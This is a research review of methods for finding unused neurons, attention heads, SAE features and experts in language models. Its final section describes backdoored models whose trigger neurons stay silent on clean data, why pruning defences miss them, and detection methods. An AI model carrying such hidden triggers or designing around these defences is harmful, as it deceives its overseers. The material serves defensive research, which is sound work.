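The simplest way to look for unused parts in a trained language model is to run a lot of text through it and record which neurons and attention heads are active. This doesn't require a posterior. Researchers find plenty of inactivity this way, but most of it depends on the input, and a neuron or head that is inactive on one sample of text can be essential on another.

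### Dead neurons in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, took this approach with OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They looked at neurons in the feedforward layers, which process each token separately. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either positive or exactly zero. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopaedia articles, code and medical abstracts. These "dead" neurons appeared only in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

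Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly handle simple patterns, such as individual words, and that a large model has enough neurons to give many of these patterns their own. The largest model they studied had 5,351 neurons that each detect one to five tokens, usually variants of one word. One of them detects "weather", so it would look dead on any sample without that word. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that their dead neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

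A neuron that is silent on a sample of 20 million tokens may still respond to rare patterns. If it fires on each token independently with probability $q$, the chance that it stays silent throughout the sample is $(1-q)^{20{,}000{,}000}$, which drops below 5% when $q$ is above about one in 6.7 million. A neuron at that limit would still fire about 150 times in every billion tokens. Silence on real text rules out even less, because a rare topic tends to fill a few documents and be absent from the rest.

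### Activations that are almost zero

Newer language models rarely produce exact zeros. Most of them use a gated feedforward layer,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_d\big((W_u x) \odot \sigma(W_g x)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\sigma$ is usually SiLU or GELU. SiLU turns $t$ into $t/(1+e^{-t})$, which is −0.27 at $t = -1$ and −0.03 at $t = -5$. It gets close to zero for very negative inputs but equals zero only at $t = 0$. Counting silent neurons therefore no longer works, and researchers have to decide how small an activation can be before it stops mattering.

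Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, use the model's accuracy to decide how many activations can be treated as zero. For each activation vector, they keep the largest entries until these make up a fraction $p$ of the total absolute value, and set the rest to zero. With activations of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $p = 0.9$, only the first two remain, so the sparsity is 60%. They then lower $p$ to find the critical sparsity, which is the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. The table gives the critical sparsity for the vector inside the large brackets above, which has one entry per neuron.

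| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma3-4B | 59% | 63% |
| Gemma3-12B | 69% | 79% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 69% |

Larger models generally tolerate more sparsity, although the pretrained Qwen models don't follow this pattern consistently.

The rule chooses different neurons for different inputs, so an engineer couldn't simply delete 74% of the neurons in Gemma3-27B. If the rule chose a random 26% of the neurons on each token, fewer than 1% would remain unchosen after 16 tokens. Real choices overlap more than random ones, so the share of neurons that are never needed could be anywhere between almost zero and 74%.

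Critical sparsity also depends on the task. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that writes by refining a whole passage over many steps, critical sparsity ranged from 51% on one test of common sense to 83% on another. The set of neurons that mattered also changed substantially between the first refinement step and later ones. Szatkowski and colleagues therefore doubt that a threshold tuned on one data set will work on others. These results fit the view that a neuron's relevance changes from input to input.

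### Which heads are inactive?

The finding by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues that more than 12% of attention heads can be zeroed on a typical input depends on how they identified those heads. They tried 12 scores on 14 models. Six are direct measurements:

- how much attention the head gives to the first token
- how concentrated its attention is
- the size of the first token's value vector
- the average size of all the value vectors
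- the size of the head's output at the last token
- the average size of its output

The other six scores divide each measurement by its average over the heads in the same layer. To test a score, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed all the heads it selected and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

A head's average output size, relative to the rest of the layer, agreed best with ablation. This measure ranked first for eight of the 14 models and in the top three for 13. Earlier work had relied on attention to the first token, because unneeded attention often goes there. That token's value vector is often close to zero, so a head that attends only to it outputs almost nothing. But its value vector isn't always that small, and other tokens can have small value vectors too.

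| Model | Heads zeroed, chosen by attention to the first token | Heads zeroed, best of the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

Each figure is the largest share of heads that could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The 12.2% average is slightly high because it uses whichever score did best for each model on the same test. But zeroing all the selected heads at once is a stronger check than removing them one by one, since the selected heads can't compensate for one another.

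A head that is inactive on one kind of text may be active on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head that is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on computer code from GitHub. A researcher who tested it only on Wikipedia would conclude that the model does not need it.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested it on questions that the intact model had answered correctly both from a list of options and in its own words. The pruned model could still pick the right option but no longer produce the answer for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. The first token of the answer had usually slipped only a few places, to a median rank of 3.5 among the model's candidates for the next token. The study removed weights rather than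 heads, but an MMLU score could miss the same kind of damage after removing either.

### Features that fire rarely

ARD can prune a feature that has fired many times. Suppose a researcher fits Bishop's ARD model to one million activation vectors from a layer with 1,000 dimensions. The number of variables per data point, $r$, is 0.001, so a factor survives only if the sample variance along its direction is at least

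$$\left(\sqrt{0.001} + \sqrt{1.001}\right)^2 \approx 1.065$$

times the noise variance. Now take a feature that is active on one input in 10,000 and moves the activations by five noise standard deviations each time. On those inputs it contributes 25 times the noise variance. Averaged over all inputs, it adds only 25/10,000, or 0.0025, to the ratio, and it needs to add about 0.065. ARD therefore prunes it, although it has fired 100 times.

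More data help only slowly. When $r$ is small, the required excess is about $2\sqrt{d/N}$, which falls to 0.0025 at roughly 640 million inputs, after the feature has fired 64,000 times. This estimate assumes that the sample variance equals the true variance. Noise tends to inflate the largest sample variance, so a column might survive at about 180 million inputs, but it would point mostly in a random direction. By the standard random-matrix formula, its squared cosine with the feature's direction would be only about 0.09, compared with 0.75 at 640 million.

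A neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about 2,000 times in a sample the size of Voita and colleagues'. They count activations, so they would classify it as alive, but ARD would prune the corresponding factor even with that many inputs.

A researcher who already knows the feature's direction would find strong evidence for it in the million inputs. About half of the 100 firings would be more than five noise standard deviations from zero, while noise alone would produce a value that far out in the same direction about 0.3 times in a million inputs. A Gaussian factor model can't use this evidence.

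A prior that favors rare, large values could make the feature detectable sooner. Suppose the model has an on-off factor with the right frequency and size. Each firing then improves the log likelihood by about 3.5 nats on average, compared with a model of pure noise. At 1,000 firings, the BIC-style penalty for the column's 1,000 loadings is about 3,450 nats, roughly equal to the total gain from those firings. The feature would therefore be worth including after about 10 million inputs instead of 640 million. This estimate is rough and assumes that the fitting procedure can find the right direction in 1,000 dimensions.

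*Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (2018) supports the idea with theory for a related problem, detecting a hidden vector in a noisy symmetric matrix. Below a certain signal strength, no test that uses only the matrix's eigenvalues, which correspond to the variances that PCA measures, can detect the vector. If fewer than about 9% of the vector's entries are nonzero, other tests can detect it at some strengths below that limit, but one of the known methods is an exhaustive search, which would take far too long on a large matrix.

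Language models seem to reserve some neurons for rare cases. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, found that GPT-2 XL and Pythia models use additional neurons to predict rare tokens, beyond those that suffice for common ones. These neurons are scattered through the layer, so an engineer can't protect them by leaving one block of neurons intact. An ablation test that averages over ordinary text gives rare tokens little weight, so it could easily class these neurons as unimportant.

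### Copies and backups

Ablation can miss redundant components, such as the six vowel neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which look dispensable until all of them are gone.

An ablation can also have no effect because another component compensates for the missing one or was already cancelling its output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates both cases with a toy model in which the output is $y = x + f(x,u)$ and the component $x$ normally equals the input $u$. In the self-repair case, $f$ is zero while $x$ is intact and becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, so $y$ equals $u$ either way. In the erasure case, $f = -x$, so $y$ is zero either way. Removing $x$ alone doesn't change $y$ in either case, but removing $x$ and $f$ together distinguishes them, because $y$ then falls from $u$ to zero under self-repair and stays at zero under erasure.

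The name-copying heads in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair. In the intact model, the right name's logit is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing the three primary heads lowers this difference by only 0.28, because the eight backup heads take over. Removing all 11 heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also proves that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a head that does nothing, in which case no score calculated from those measurements can tell them apart, however much text the researcher runs.

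*Conditional Co-Ablation* finds backup heads by measuring each head's ablation effect twice, with the primary heads present and with them removed, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. For the 141 other heads in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 evaluations of the model, while testing every pair of heads would take more than 10,000. A randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that leaves the primary heads in place. But the researcher has to know which heads are primary. When the method started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than chance.

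Self-repair can come from sources other than spare copies. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from a range of models and tested the models on text like their training data. They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct next token's logit with how far that logit fell when the head was removed. If a head contributes 0.5 logits directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found repair in many later layers, but it was generally incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original contribution.

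Perhaps 30% of the repair after a head was removed came from normalisation, a step that divides the activation vector by its own size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so dividing by its size scales up what remains. This can hide the loss of the head even if no other component has learned to do its job. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence of a backup, as well as weak evidence that the head is unused.

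ARD merges duplicates, which suits a factor model because one column can replace both. Deleting one of two copies from a trained network can be just as harmless, as long as the other copy remains.

### SAE features that don't recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its best match in the other SAE was the same for the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Only 42% of latents were shared between SAEs trained on a small Pythia model, and 30% between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Even across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Latents that fired least often were the least likely to recur, but many unshared latents had a clear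 meaning.

If another SAE represents the same activations without a particular latent, that latent isn't indispensable, but the second SAE may capture the same information using different directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of this from 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. A latent counted as stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and as unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The individual unstable latents changed between runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace each time, which resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis.

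Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much the unstable latents matter. These latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. This suggests that many of them are less important on average, and not just interchangeable. But an average over tokens has the same weakness as ARD, because it can't show whether a latent is essential on the few tokens where it fires.

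Some of the disagreement between SAEs comes from too little training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. Only 2% of the features closely matched the larger run when the SAE was trained on 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run at 5 million tokens. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found a reproducible set of features, and a finding that a latent is unused may apply only to that SAE's dictionary.

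### When the inputs change

A component can also look unused because the test leaves out a whole class of inputs. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, tested this on models that divide each layer into dozens or hundreds of small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Their pruning method scores an expert by the average size of its output, weighted by how strongly the model selects it. This avoids ARD's problem with rare features, because the average covers only the tokens that reach the expert, so a rarely used expert can still score highly. But an expert that no test token reaches scores zero and is pruned first.

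Rasymas and Kvedaras scored experts on English text and removed the lowest-scoring 25%. Across four models, reading comprehension fell by a median of 1.7 percentage points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. One version of Qwen3-30B lost one point in English, while its Lithuanian accuracy fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing. Scoring the experts on Lithuanian text instead prevented most of the Lithuanian loss and never significantly reduced English comprehension. The two sets of retained experts overlapped by 90% to 94%, so the damage came from removing a small number of experts that scored low on English text.

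Planted behaviours are a harder case because someone has hidden them on purpose. An attacker can train a model to behave normally on ordinary inputs but harmfully when a particular trigger appears. Any neurons that respond only to the trigger are silent on every input without it, just as unused neurons are. Bayesian model reduction can't distinguish the two, because the outgoing weights of any neuron that is silent on all the data have a removal score of zero.

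A defender might delete such neurons anyway. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) tested this on image and speech networks, among others, by removing neurons in order of their average activation on clean inputs, starting with the lowest. Removing the first neurons affected neither normal accuracy nor the planted behaviour. The next ones served mainly the planted behaviour, so removing them weakened it with little loss of normal accuracy. Further removals reduced normal accuracy, and the defender stopped once it had dropped by more than 4 percentage points.

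 The pruned networks in these tests resisted the attack.

Pruning defends against a planted behaviour only if that behaviour relies on neurons that normal inputs leave silent, and an attacker who expects pruning can design around it. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that pruning alone can't remove planted behaviours without seriously harming performance. Combining it with further training on clean data works better, even against attackers who anticipate pruning, but can lower the model's accuracy if the clean data set is small. Researchers still use pruning as a baseline for language models, for example in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025).

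Other methods look for signs of the trigger instead of silent neurons. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, to measure how strongly features affect one another. In a small language model with a planted behaviour, features interacted unusually strongly on the trigger, although the crosscoder's training data contained no triggered text. This measurement could help flag an attack as it happens, but it requires an input that contains the trigger.

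*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) considers a defender who doesn't know the trigger. On two language models with planted behaviours, its method found groups of prompts that resembled the trigger in wording or theme. None of those prompts set off the behaviour, so the model's answers to them would not have revealed it.
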